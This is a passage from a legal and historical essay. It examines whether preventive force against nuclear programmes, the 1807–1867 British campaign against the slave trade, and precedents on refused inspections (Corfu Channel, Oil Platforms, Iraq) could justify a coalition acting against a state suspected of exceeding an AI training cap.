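The theory of a continuing war has serious weaknesses. Shany and Cohen defended the June 2025 attack as part of a war that Iran was waging through its armed allies, but they found the 2026 attack harder to justify. Ceasefires had since ended or sharply reduced the fighting, and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. According to Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026), there was no sign that Iran was about to attack American forces, and Israel had been planning the operation for months. The theory is also too broad, because if a ceasefire leaves the original right of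 self-defence intact whenever both sides keep preparing for war, either side could start fighting again months later without a new reason.

### How other governments reacted

International lawyers largely agreed that the 2026 war was unlawful, but many Western governments were reluctant to say so. Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Britain, France and Germany first said only that they had not taken part. Spain opposed the operation, Italy later said it was unlawful, and France criticised it on legal grounds but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Several Gulf states were angrier with Iran, whose missiles had hit their territory.

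Some ministers were unusually frank about the law. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said the operation did not comply with the rules but governments had to weigh this against reality. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said classifying the events under international law would have little effect. Shany and Cohen see a return of the "illegal but legitimate" defence used for Kosovo. They link it partly to Iran's massacre of thousands of protesters in January 2026, which left few governments willing to speak up for Iran.

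These reactions may encourage a government considering a similar attack, since it might lose little support from its allies, but they do much less to change the law. Prévot's statement supports the existing rule, because he thought the United States and Israel had broken it.

### Iran's programme after the strikes

A ceasefire halted the fighting on 8 April, and in June the two sides signed a preliminary agreement that left the nuclear programme to further negotiations, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). They soon disagreed about what it meant for inspections. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, indicated that his inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). At the end of November there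 was still no final deal, and inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites.

The strikes did lasting damage to the facilities they hit. On 28 October Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repairs or rebuilding at any of them since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Waltz's claim in March that Iran was trying to reconstitute its nuclear programme. But Grossi was speaking only about the damaged sites, which his inspectors could not enter, and Israel's prime minister had accused Iran of moving the work elsewhere.

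The IAEA also knows much less about Iran than it did before the strikes. Shortly after the first strikes, Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency (Radio Farda, 2025). Inspectors later visited some undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026, but they have not been able to check what happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency thinks that would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

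Israel's attack on 13 June 2025 prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about the plant the day before, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day of the attack. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Diplomatic pressure has not reopened the sites to inspectors. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany then accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

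Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war has ended for good and the United States has met its conditions. These include ending a naval blockade and paying reparations, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. A deputy foreign minister suggested that inspections were really meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the UN nuclear agency could not demand access while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

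The strikes left Iran with fewer working facilities, but they also made it harder for outsiders to tell what Iran does with its remaining uranium. Judging whether the strikes succeeded means weighing those two results against each other, which no one can do properly until inspectors find the uranium.

### Karimi's case against a new exception

Karimi finished his study shortly before the war of 2026. Adding the 2003 invasion of Iraq to the earlier cases, he estimates that nearly a third of the world's states have taken part in or supported such uses of force. He accepts that new practice could in theory add an exception to the ban on force. He also thinks reactions have changed, since the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel in 1981 but reached no agreement in 2025. He thinks this may be an early sign of a new rule, but that the practice is still far from settled.

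Part of his argument is that the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion, declined to treat possession of nuclear weapons as automatically an unlawful threat of force. There is even less reason to treat a programme to build them that way. Such programmes usually take years, so it is hard to call an attack imminent while the work is still going on.

Breaking the NPT also doesn't make it lawful to bomb a country. Under the law of state responsibility, the country must stop the breach and repair any harm, but the law does not provide for punishment. Karimi cites Ukraine's case against Russia, which claimed in 2022 that it was using force to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice doubted that the Genocide Convention allowed Russia to use force for that purpose. Karimi reasons that if a state may not use force on its own to stop genocide, it can hardly do so to enforce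 a nuclear treaty.

Finally, he considers whether enough governments have accepted the attacks. The Court held in 1996 that it could not find *opinio juris* on a question that profoundly divided states, and states are divided about these attacks. The standard for changing a peremptory norm is even higher.

Karimi's conclusion is sound, but the trend he describes may be less clear than it looks. Osirak is the only case that drew unanimous condemnation, and governments had already disagreed about Cuba nineteen years earlier. They may also have treated Iran differently from Iraq for political reasons, since the IAEA's board had just found Iran in breach of its commitments and Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in the previous year. The 2026 war gives little reason to revise Karimi's conclusion, because several American allies questioned the war's legality and others avoided the question.

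### The case that the Osirak raid was lawful

In his article on Osirak, D'Amato began with the wording of Article 2(4), which bans force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Israel had taken no Iraqi territory and left Iraq's government in power. It had only stopped Iraq from using part of its land in a particular way. Article 2(4) also forbids force that conflicts with the UN's purposes, but D'Amato counted arms control among those purposes. He thought other countries might also have benefited from the raid, since Iraq was then fighting a war of aggression against Iran.

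He doubted that inspections were a reliable safeguard, because Iraq could one day expel the inspectors and announce that it was building a bomb. He also thought that the Security Council's failure to penalize Israel tended to show that the raid was legal, but that Israel still owed compensation for the damage and deaths it had caused.

This argument would suit the coalition better than self-defence. An airstrike on the data centre would take none of R's territory and leave its government in place. The coalition would not have to prove an armed attack or identify an attacker.

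Most lawyers reject D'Amato's reading. Smaller countries wanted the words about territory and independence in the Charter to strengthen the ban on force, not to leave room for short raids. Britain made a similar argument in the *Corfu Channel* case after sweeping mines from Albanian waters without permission, but the Court ruled in 1949 that it had violated Albania's sovereignty. Even D'Amato's reading would not easily cover the 2026 war. He said the Osirak raid would have been unlawful if it had begun a campaign against Iraq's political independence, and killing a country's leader while telling its people that their freedom is at hand comes close to such a campaign.

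Even the raid's defenders did not agree on the rule that would make it lawful. D'Amato did not accept Israel's own justification, anticipatory self-defence, because he thought it might make the limits in Article 51 meaningless. He also feared that a clear ban on striking first might one day be all that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from nuclear war. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli legal scholar, defended the raid on the ground that Iraq had been at war with Israel since 1948 and had never signed an armistice.

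### Why changing justifications do not make custom

The attackers' explanations do not show the shared belief in a right to destroy dangerous programmes that a new custom would require.

| Attack | Legal ground the attacker gave | Could the coalition use it against R? |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | A recommendation by a regional organisation | Only through a regional pact, and even then Article 53 would be an obstacle |
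| Osirak, 1981 | Self-defence against a future nuclear attack | Yes, but the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | None at the time | No |
| Iran, June 2025 (Israel) | Self-defence as a last resort against an existential threat | Perhaps, but governments were divided |
| Iran, June 2025 (United States) | Defence of Israel | Only if R had attacked an ally or was about to |
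| Iran, 2026 | Continuation of an existing war | No, because R has attacked nobody |

In most of these cases the attacker said that an existing rule allowed what it had done, and under *Nicaragua* such a justification confirms the ban on force. Karimi considers the invasion of Iraq the most significant precedent for a new exception because more than thirty states joined it, but that invasion was also defended under existing law. Just Security notes that the United States justified it by saying that Iraq had broken a Security Council ceasefire resolution, and did not rely on preventive self-defence.

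When a government keeps changing its explanation, other states cannot tell what they would be agreeing to. A country that supported the United States in March 2026 might have believed that Iran was about to attack, that the war of 2025 had never ended, or simply that Iran should not have a bomb. Support given for such different reasons cannot be counted together as acceptance of a new right.

But states could widen the existing exception for self-defence without announcing a new one. If governments keep describing preventive attacks as self-defence and others stop objecting, courts might eventually read Article 51 more broadly, because how states apply a treaty can affect its meaning. Opinio Juris argues that the Charter's rule on self-defence already "survives only as vocabulary". Shany and Cohen see signs that states are returning to a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which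 they think would be easy to abuse. Fair Observer's *International Law Won't Save Us in the Iran War* (2026) argues that powerful states have always been able to stretch the idea of an imminent attack.

It is too early to conclude that the ban on force has gone. In the week the war began, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion. They still treat the ban as law when Russia breaks it. That may be hypocritical, but governments that wanted to abandon the rule would have no reason to keep invoking it.

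### What would settle the question

A judgment from the International Court of Justice would come closest to settling whether the law has changed. Iran cannot simply sue, because neither the United States nor Israel accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion without their consent, as it did on nuclear weapons. An opinion would not be binding but would carry great weight. The Court would probably reject a right to attack weapons programmes early, because its decisions on self-defence have been strict for decades, as Shany and Cohen complain.

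Governments could also change the rule themselves. Amending the Charter would require approval from two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A customary right would need open support from states in every region, including those that might become targets. Governments would have to agree on which programmes are dangerous enough to attack, how much evidence an attacker needs and who should assess it. The United States did not propose answers to these questions in either of its letters on Iran. Governments could instead reinforce the existing rule by uniting against the next attack, as they did in 1981. The division over Iran would then look more like a reaction to one unpopular government than the beginning of a new rule.

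If the coalition bombed R and openly claimed a right to stop unmonitored AI training, other governments would have a definite claim to accept or reject. If they accepted it, the law could begin to change for later cases. But the coalition would still have broken the law in force when it attacked.

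## Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The attacks on nuclear sites lasted hours or weeks, so they are a poor guide to whether one country can hold others to a limit permanently. Britain tried to do that for sixty years. After Parliament banned the slave trade for British subjects in 1807, British governments paid, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them give it up too. The Atlantic trade ended in 1867. British force helped end it, but only against countries too weak to fight back, and even then Britain claimed to be enforcing a promise the other country had made.

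### The courts rule against the navy

Britain began by seizing foreign slave ships without their governments' consent. A British court at Freetown, in Sierra Leone, decided what happened to the ships. Its chief judge, Robert Thorpe, held that slavery violated the law of nature, so foreigners could trade in slaves only if their own law allowed it and a treaty with Britain recognised that law. The court freed 1,991 captives between 1807 and 1811, according to Helfman (2006) in the Yale Law Journal. By 1815 Spanish owners were complaining about more than 200 lost ships.

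Some of the motives were self-interested. Captors received a bounty of £40 for each man they freed, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child, and leading merchants in Freetown bought the captured ships cheaply. The colony forced some of the freed Africans to work as apprentices. In October 1815 an admiralty lawyer advised the Foreign Secretary that no English court had ever accepted a right to seize genuinely Spanish slave ships.

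The report of *Le Louis* (High Court of Admiralty, 1817) describes how a British cutter captured a French ship off West Africa in March 1816, after its crew had killed eight of the British and wounded twelve. The Freetown court condemned the ship, and its owners appealed. Lawyers for the Crown argued that France had already abolished the slave trade, and that a court should not help criminals recover their property.

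Sir William Scott ordered the ship's return. He held that in peacetime a navy could search foreign ships only if they were pirates or a treaty allowed it. Slave traders were not pirates, because they did not attack ships of every nation, and France had refused to put a right of search in its treaty with Britain. Scott added that a country could not assume rights it did not have "merely because she means to apply them to a laudable purpose".

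The US Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *The Antelope* (1825). The case concerned a Spanish slave ship that a privateer had captured and that an American patrol later found near the coast with more than 280 Africans on board. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, but reasoned that the law of nations depended on what states did, and they had all once allowed the trade. Each state could give it up for itself, but "no one can rightfully impose a rule on another". Even if a ship's own country had banned the trade, foreign courts could not enforce that ban.

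Marshall's argument is a nineteenth-century version of the strict view of State R's case. The coalition could answer that R endangers the coalition's own citizens, whereas Britain was protecting foreigners. Helfman reads Scott's ruling as applying only while the slave trade did not threaten Britain's own security. But the coalition would then be relying on self-defence again, and would have difficulty showing an armed attack.

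### Buying the right to search

Britain therefore had to get consent. Portugal agreed in 1815 to give up the trade north of the equator, and Britain paid it £300,000. Spain agreed in 1817 to end its trade by May 1820, and received £400,000. Treaties with both countries and the Netherlands then allowed each side's warships to search the other's merchant ships. Courts with judges from both countries, called mixed commissions, decided whether to condemn a captured ship, and nobody could appeal their decisions. The courts could not punish the crew, whom they handed over to the crew's own government.

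Helfman argues that Thorpe's seizures, though unlawful, helped get the slave-trading countries to negotiate. If so, illegal enforcement gave Britain something to bargain with. But the circumstances were unusual, because Spain and Portugal had needed British troops to drive out Napoleon's army. This may explain why the British government tolerated the seizures for as long as it did.

The treaties were easy to evade at first. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) describes how slave traders switched to the flag of any country that had not agreed to searches, often the United States. Britain also had to persuade each country to let the courts condemn ships that were equipped for slaving but carried no slaves when the navy caught them. Without that rule, a captain could wait offshore with an empty hold until the patrol had gone.

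European colonies in the West Indies, the United States and Brazil imported 771,000 slaves in the 1790s. From 1811 to 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. By a common estimate, British patrols off West Africa freed about 150,000 people in half a century.

### Portugal, 1839

By the late 1830s Portugal had promised to restrict the trade but would not accept the searches Britain wanted. In August 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships anyway. The Act, printed in UK Parliament's *Legislation on the slave trade*, let British courts judge the captured ships and protected British officers from lawsuits.

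The Spectator, a London weekly, thought this law would be "utter madness" if Portugal were powerful instead of weak, and asked whether Lord Palmerston, the Foreign Secretary, would dare propose it against the United States. Portugal prepared a protest to all the powers of Europe, as The Spectator reported in August, but none of them came to its defence.

The Act was slow to produce an agreement, and Portugal signed a new treaty against the slave trade only in 1842. In August of that year, Palmerston's successor, Lord Aberdeen, told the House of Lords that talks had been suspended for most of the previous three years, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. With the treaty concluded, Parliament repealed the part of the Act that applied to Portuguese ships.

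### Brazil and the promise of 1826

Brazil had made Britain a much clearer promise. In a convention signed in November 1826, partly to secure British recognition of its independence, it agreed to end the trade three years after ratification, after which any Brazilian who traded in slaves would count as a pirate. UK Parliament's *An Act to carry into Execution a Convention* (1827) recites the promise in full. Brazil also passed its own ban in 1831, but officials hardly enforced it, and ships went on landing slaves in large numbers.

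Britain and Brazil had also agreed to searches and mixed commissions, but that arrangement ended in 1845 after Brazil gave notice. Only the first article of the 1826 convention remained, as a speaker later told the House of Commons (Hansard). The British government argued that this article made Brazilian slave traders pirates, so its navy could seize them and its courts could condemn their ships. Parliament agreed in August 1845 and passed what became known as the Aberdeen Act.

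Brazil replied that it had promised to punish its own subjects as pirates, not to let Britain punish them. Brazil had the stronger argument. Marshall had already explained that one country's courts do not enforce another's criminal law, and a treaty that calls a crime piracy does not clearly change that. Scott had also held that a right of search needed a treaty, and Brazil had just ended the arrangement that gave Britain that right.

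Some people in Britain agreed. During the debate on the bill, Thomas Milner Gibson called it something like a penal law against a friendly power (Hansard). In 1849 British petitioners described it as an unjust aggression that offended Brazil's national honour without hastening the end of the trade (Hansard). Palmerston defended both Acts by saying that Portugal and Brazil had declined to keep their commitments (Hansard).

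A modern lawyer might call Palmerston's defence a claim to take countermeasures, because Britain was responding to a broken promise made to Britain. The coalition could not make that claim against R, because R has promised nothing.

### How the Brazilian trade ended

For five years the Aberdeen Act seemed to fail. The British Foreign Office estimated that the number of slaves landed in Brazil rose from about 19,000 in 1845 to 60,000 in 1848, even though Britain had increased its West African patrol from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty. Britain was partly to blame. In 1846 it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, so British shoppers bought more slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba. This increased demand for slaves while the navy was trying to cut off the supply.

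In June 1850 the navy moved from the open sea into Brazil's harbours. HMS *Cormorant* seized slave ships at Paranaguá and exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort as it left. Kaufmann and Pape, who call the campaign a short undeclared war, write that British crews elsewhere burned slave ships and depots on shore and even pursued traders inland. On 4 September Brazil passed a new law against importing slaves, and this time enforced it.

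Landings of captives fell sharply as a result. The Foreign Office estimated them at about 54,000 in 1849, 23,000 in 1850, 3,300 in 1851 and fewer than 1,000 in 1852. At about 450 captives a ship, that is roughly 120 successful voyages in 1849 and about two in 1852.

Historians disagree about how much of this was Britain's doing. Leslie Bethell, in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade* (1970), treats the naval attacks as decisive. Dale Graden has emphasised slave resistance in Brazil and the fear of revolts, which made it look dangerous to bring in more captives from Africa. Jeffrey Needell accepts that British pressure mattered but gives more weight to the Brazilian cabinet, which was strong enough by 1850 to confront the slave traders. Eusébio de Queirós, the minister behind the law, said that the government had already been preparing to act, and that their large debts to the traders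 had turned landowners against them.

The timing supports Bethell's account. Brazil had left its earlier ban unenforced for nearly twenty years, and slave imports were close to a record until a few months before the raids. Britain forced the decision, but its warships could not have policed thousands of kilometres of coast indefinitely. It needed a functioning Brazilian government to keep the trade closed, which officials did by arresting traders and searching for newly landed slaves.

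Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. That figure seems too high because it gives Britain all the credit for Brazil's enforcement. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal governments should use force sparingly and look harder for alternatives.

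### What it cost Britain

About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate its economic cost at 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, although the items in their table add up to slightly more. No other international moral effort they examined cost nearly as large a share, and Norway, the most generous aid donor, gave about 1 per cent of its national product.

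Britain spent only 0.05 per cent of its national income on the campaign's ships, diplomacy and courts. Most of the cost came from business Britain gave up or lost by obeying its own ban, including the slave trade itself and exports to its sugar colonies in the West Indies. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

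A coalition that limits its own AI should expect something similar. Policing R might be a small burden compared with giving up products and military advantages, which the coalition's members would have to keep doing while R and others moved ahead.

British voters accepted the cost of the campaign for a surprisingly long time. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this mainly to Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption in Britain and whose votes could decide close elections. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion to withdraw the African patrol. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

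### Why it worked against some countries

The results depended heavily on which country Britain was dealing with.

| Country | What Britain did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Authorised seizures without consent in 1839 | A new treaty in 1842 |
| Brazil | Authorised seizures in 1845 and raided ports in 1850 | A ban that Brazil enforced |
| France | Searched ships under an agreement of 1831 | French anger led Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845 |
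| United States | Claimed a right to check ships' flags in 1841 and stopped ships near Cuba in 1858 | Britain backed down both times, and the US agreed to searches only in 1862 |
| Spain | Paid and pressed for treaties in 1817 and 1835 | Slaves still reached Cuba until 1867 |

Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but it still gave way to France and the United States. Its quarrel with France over searches pushed it towards an alliance with Russia that it would have preferred to avoid. France ended its trade for good by freeing its colonial slaves in 1848, after a revolution at home. The United States changed its position during the Civil War, when the slave states had left Congress. So the British record supports enforcement against R in version one of the case, where R is small, but gives almost no support to enforcement against a nuclear power.

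The navy could also find and identify slave ships. They had to cross an ocean, and a boarding party could recognise the shackles, extra water and planks for a slave deck. R's data centre is even easier to find than a ship, but looking at the building would not reveal what its chips were being used to train. The coalition needs to send inspectors inside, and R has refused to admit them.

Britain's campaign did some good even during the decades when it failed to end the slave trade, because every ship it stopped saved the people on board, even if ten others got through. Britain tried payments, treaties, patrols and finally raids, and nearly a quarter of a century passed between Brazil's promise to end the trade and the law that fulfilled it. Enforcement that slow would come too late to stop R, which needs only a month for its training run.

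By 1850 Britain had also made treaties with most of the other seafaring countries. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a network across Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and Africa, and a growing consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a crime against humanity. Brazil's foreign minister, Paulino José Soares de Sousa, told its parliament in July 1850 that the country could not hold out against Britain when nearly everyone else had abandoned the trade.

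Even with these advantages, Britain wanted Brazil's promise of 1826 as a legal basis for the Aberdeen Act. The coalition could try to get a similar promise from R before it needs one, for instance by selling chips only to governments that accept the cap and inspections. If R then broke the promise, the coalition could lawfully respond with countermeasures. The UN Charter would still forbid a raid like the one by the *Cormorant* that ended the Brazilian trade.

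## What a refusal of inspection proves

The coalition suspects State R of training a model above the cap, but R won't allow inspections. The coalition can't check directly, as a British boarding party could by searching the hold of a suspected slave ship. R's refusal breaks no rule, because R never agreed to inspections and the Security Council has not ordered them, but it could still be evidence that R is exceeding the cap. Judges, weapons inspectors and intelligence services have all had to interpret a government's refusal to admit outsiders, and those who were most confident in their interpretation made the worst mistake.

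### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain accused Albania of helping two Yugoslav ships to lay the mines. Its main witness was a naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto Yugoslav minesweepers. The International Court of Justice (1949) found this evidence insufficient for such a grave charge and never decided who had laid the mines.

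Britain argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines in the Corfu Channel. The Court held that controlling a territory does not in itself show that a government knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But exclusive control can keep a victim from getting direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence if it leaves no reasonable doubt.

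The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong. It had watched the channel closely enough to fire towards British cruisers in May 1946. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The Court sent naval experts, who found in a test on a moonless night that people at an Albanian lookout post could clearly see and hear a blacked-out motor ship. Albania had also protested about the British navy but never about the mines. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

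R alone controls its data centre, so the coalition would also like to rely on inference. But the Court relaxed its approach to proof for "the victim of a breach of international law". Britain had already lost sailors and had ships damaged, whereas the coalition would be using circumstantial evidence to show that someone would be harmed in the future.

The Court added that a state may have to explain itself when someone has broken international law on its territory, and cannot simply plead ignorance. Nobody has yet broken international law in R. Even so, the coalition would do well to question R before asking to inspect, because R would find it harder to justify silence about a danger to its neighbours than keeping foreign inspectors out.

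### Secret orders and an illegal search

Britain also withheld evidence. The Court asked for naval orders that might have shown whether the warships had instructions to spy on Albania's coastal defences, but Britain pleaded naval secrecy and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court declined to draw any conclusion from this refusal that the events themselves did not support, and it ruled that Britain had not violated Albania's sovereignty on the day of the explosions. R could ask for the same treatment if it refused inspection to protect military secrets.

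Britain lost the part of the case about how it had collected its evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, it swept the channel for mines against Albania's express wishes, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. It said it had to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The coalition might make the same argument for raiding R's data centre to seize its records. The Court unanimously found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. It described the right that Britain claimed as "the manifestation of a policy of force" and said that in practice only the most powerful states could use it.

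Britain's penalty was light, however. The Court treated Albania's conduct after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance and gave Albania no remedy beyond the declaration. The mines Britain found still served as evidence against Albania. A government might conclude that an illegal search is worth the embarrassment, but a raid on a guarded data centre would be much more likely to start a fight than Britain's search was.

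### The evidence in *Oil Platforms*

In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. It claimed self-defence after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, and a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. The International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States. If the evidence did not establish that Iran had fired the missile, the claim failed, and the Court did not have to decide whether Iraq had fired it.

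Much of the American evidence resembled what the coalition might have on R.

| American evidence | The Court's assessment | What the coalition might have |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures of alleged Iranian missile sites | Not clear enough | Pictures of the data centre |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw a missile pass overhead | Unreliable, since he gave his statement ten years later and saw neither the launch nor the impact | A former employee's memories |
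| Shipping bodies and journals that blamed Iran | Secondary evidence of unknown origin | Press reports about R's project |
| An Iranian threat to attack the United States, made three months earlier | Did not show that Iran was behind a later attack | Speeches about winning the AI race |
| Mines found nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian ones | "Highly suggestive, but not conclusive" | Records of chip shipments to R |

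The Court did not accept Iran's general record in place of proof about the particular missile and mine. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that Iranian forces were reportedly responsible for more than a third of about 550 attacks on shipping in that war.

The court also gave the United States no "measure of discretion" in judging whether its response was necessary. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about minelaying, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms, which made it harder to believe that destroying them was necessary. The coalition would have a similar problem if it bombed R's data centre without first telling R exactly what it was worried about.

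In *Oil Platforms*, the Court did not say how strong the proof had to be, an omission Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised in a separate opinion. Governments can fairly object that a state under threat has to act before it has evidence that would satisfy a court. But the United States had years to prepare its case and still could not prove who had fired the missile.

### Iraq's duty to disarm

Unlike R, Iraq had a duty to admit inspectors. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any material usable in nuclear weapons. Iraq had to declare what it possessed within fifteen days and accept urgent inspections. A formal ceasefire would take effect once Iraq notified the Council that it accepted the terms. Iraq gave that notice within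 days, though it called the terms unjust.

Iraq then obstructed the inspectors for years. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to intercept lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That September, Iraqi guards held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. But in 1991 it had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons without keeping good records, so it later had no way to prove that they were gone.

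The United States, Britain and, at first, France patrolled no-fly zones over northern Iraq from 1991 and southern Iraq from 1992. They said they were protecting Kurds and Shia Muslims from the Iraqi government, and cited a Security Council resolution that condemned the repression but did not authorise force. The patrols kept Iraqi aircraft out of the zones for more than a decade, but pilots could not see what was happening inside laboratories.

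In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors altogether. They left in December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

### Resolution 1441 and the revival argument

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). Iraq had to declare all its weapons programmes within 30 days. Inspectors could go anywhere, including presidential sites, and could interview people in private or take them abroad to do so. If the inspectors reported interference, the Council would meet immediately. The Council also reminded Iraq that it had repeatedly warned of "serious consequences".

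The wording was a compromise. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia had worried that the original American and British language made military action too easy. After the vote, France said that the resolution no longer allowed the automatic use of force, and Russia and China stressed that only the inspectors could report violations. The American representative said that nothing in the resolution stopped a state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions.

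The United States and Britain sought another resolution in early 2003 but could not get the votes. They relied instead on resolution 678 of 1990, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, told parliament on 17 March that the ceasefire had only suspended this authority and that Iraq's material breach had revived it.

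The argument had some support in the texts, since resolution 1441 recalled resolution 678 and the ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance of the terms. But Iraq had accepted them, and resolution 687 left "further steps" to the Council, without providing for the ceasefire to lapse if Iraq later broke the terms. Goldsmith himself had advised the prime minister ten days earlier that a new resolution would be the safest legal course. Karimi argues that the Council has to authorise force explicitly, and that finding a threat or a breach is not enough.

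The coalition has no earlier authorisation to revive against R. If the Council ordered R to admit inspectors, a refusal would be a breach, as it was for Iraq. The Council should specify in the order who decides what happens after a refusal, or the coalition could face the same dispute that arose over Iraq.

### What the inspectors reported

Inspections resumed in late November 2002. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Council that Iraq was granting access but did not seem to have genuinely accepted that it must disarm. By 14 February his teams had found only a few empty chemical munitions. Many weapons remained unaccounted for, but Blix warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist".

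The inspections established that one type of Iraqi missile could fly further than 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying those missiles on 1 March. On 7 March Blix said that he needed months, not years, to finish. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when it was invaded. The team found some chemical munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restart some programmes once sanctions ended, and had let other countries wonder whether he had banned weapons partly because he feared Iran.

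An American commission concluded in 2005 that intelligence analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof. They started from the belief that Iraq had weapons and took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. They had some reason for this belief, because Iraq had lied for years. But by that reasoning, almost nothing Iraq did could have counted in its favour. The coalition could easily judge R the same way.

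### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse

A government may refuse inspections to protect military secrets, to avoid looking weak, or because it expects punishment whatever the inspectors find. It may also suspect the inspectors of spying. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iran voiced a similar suspicion when it kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites.

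R has further reasons to refuse inspection. Anyone who copied its AI model would have most of what R had paid to create. The same data centre may also run military software or hold citizens' medical records. If R thinks the coalition might bomb the building, it also has a reason not to show the coalition's experts around.

The value of a refusal as evidence depends on how often harmless states refuse. Suppose the coalition puts the chance that R has a dangerous project at 20 per cent, and thinks a state with such a project would refuse inspectors 95 per cent of the time. If harmless states would refuse 60 per cent of the time, the chance after a refusal is

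0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28 per cent.

If harmless states would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, the answer is about 70 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show that the coalition can learn more from a refusal if it first makes an offer that a harmless state would probably accept. It could propose inspectors from neutral countries, let R keep its model on its own machines and offer chips in return. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the inspected state helps to approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. The draft gives these protections to members, but the coalition could extend them to R.

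### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

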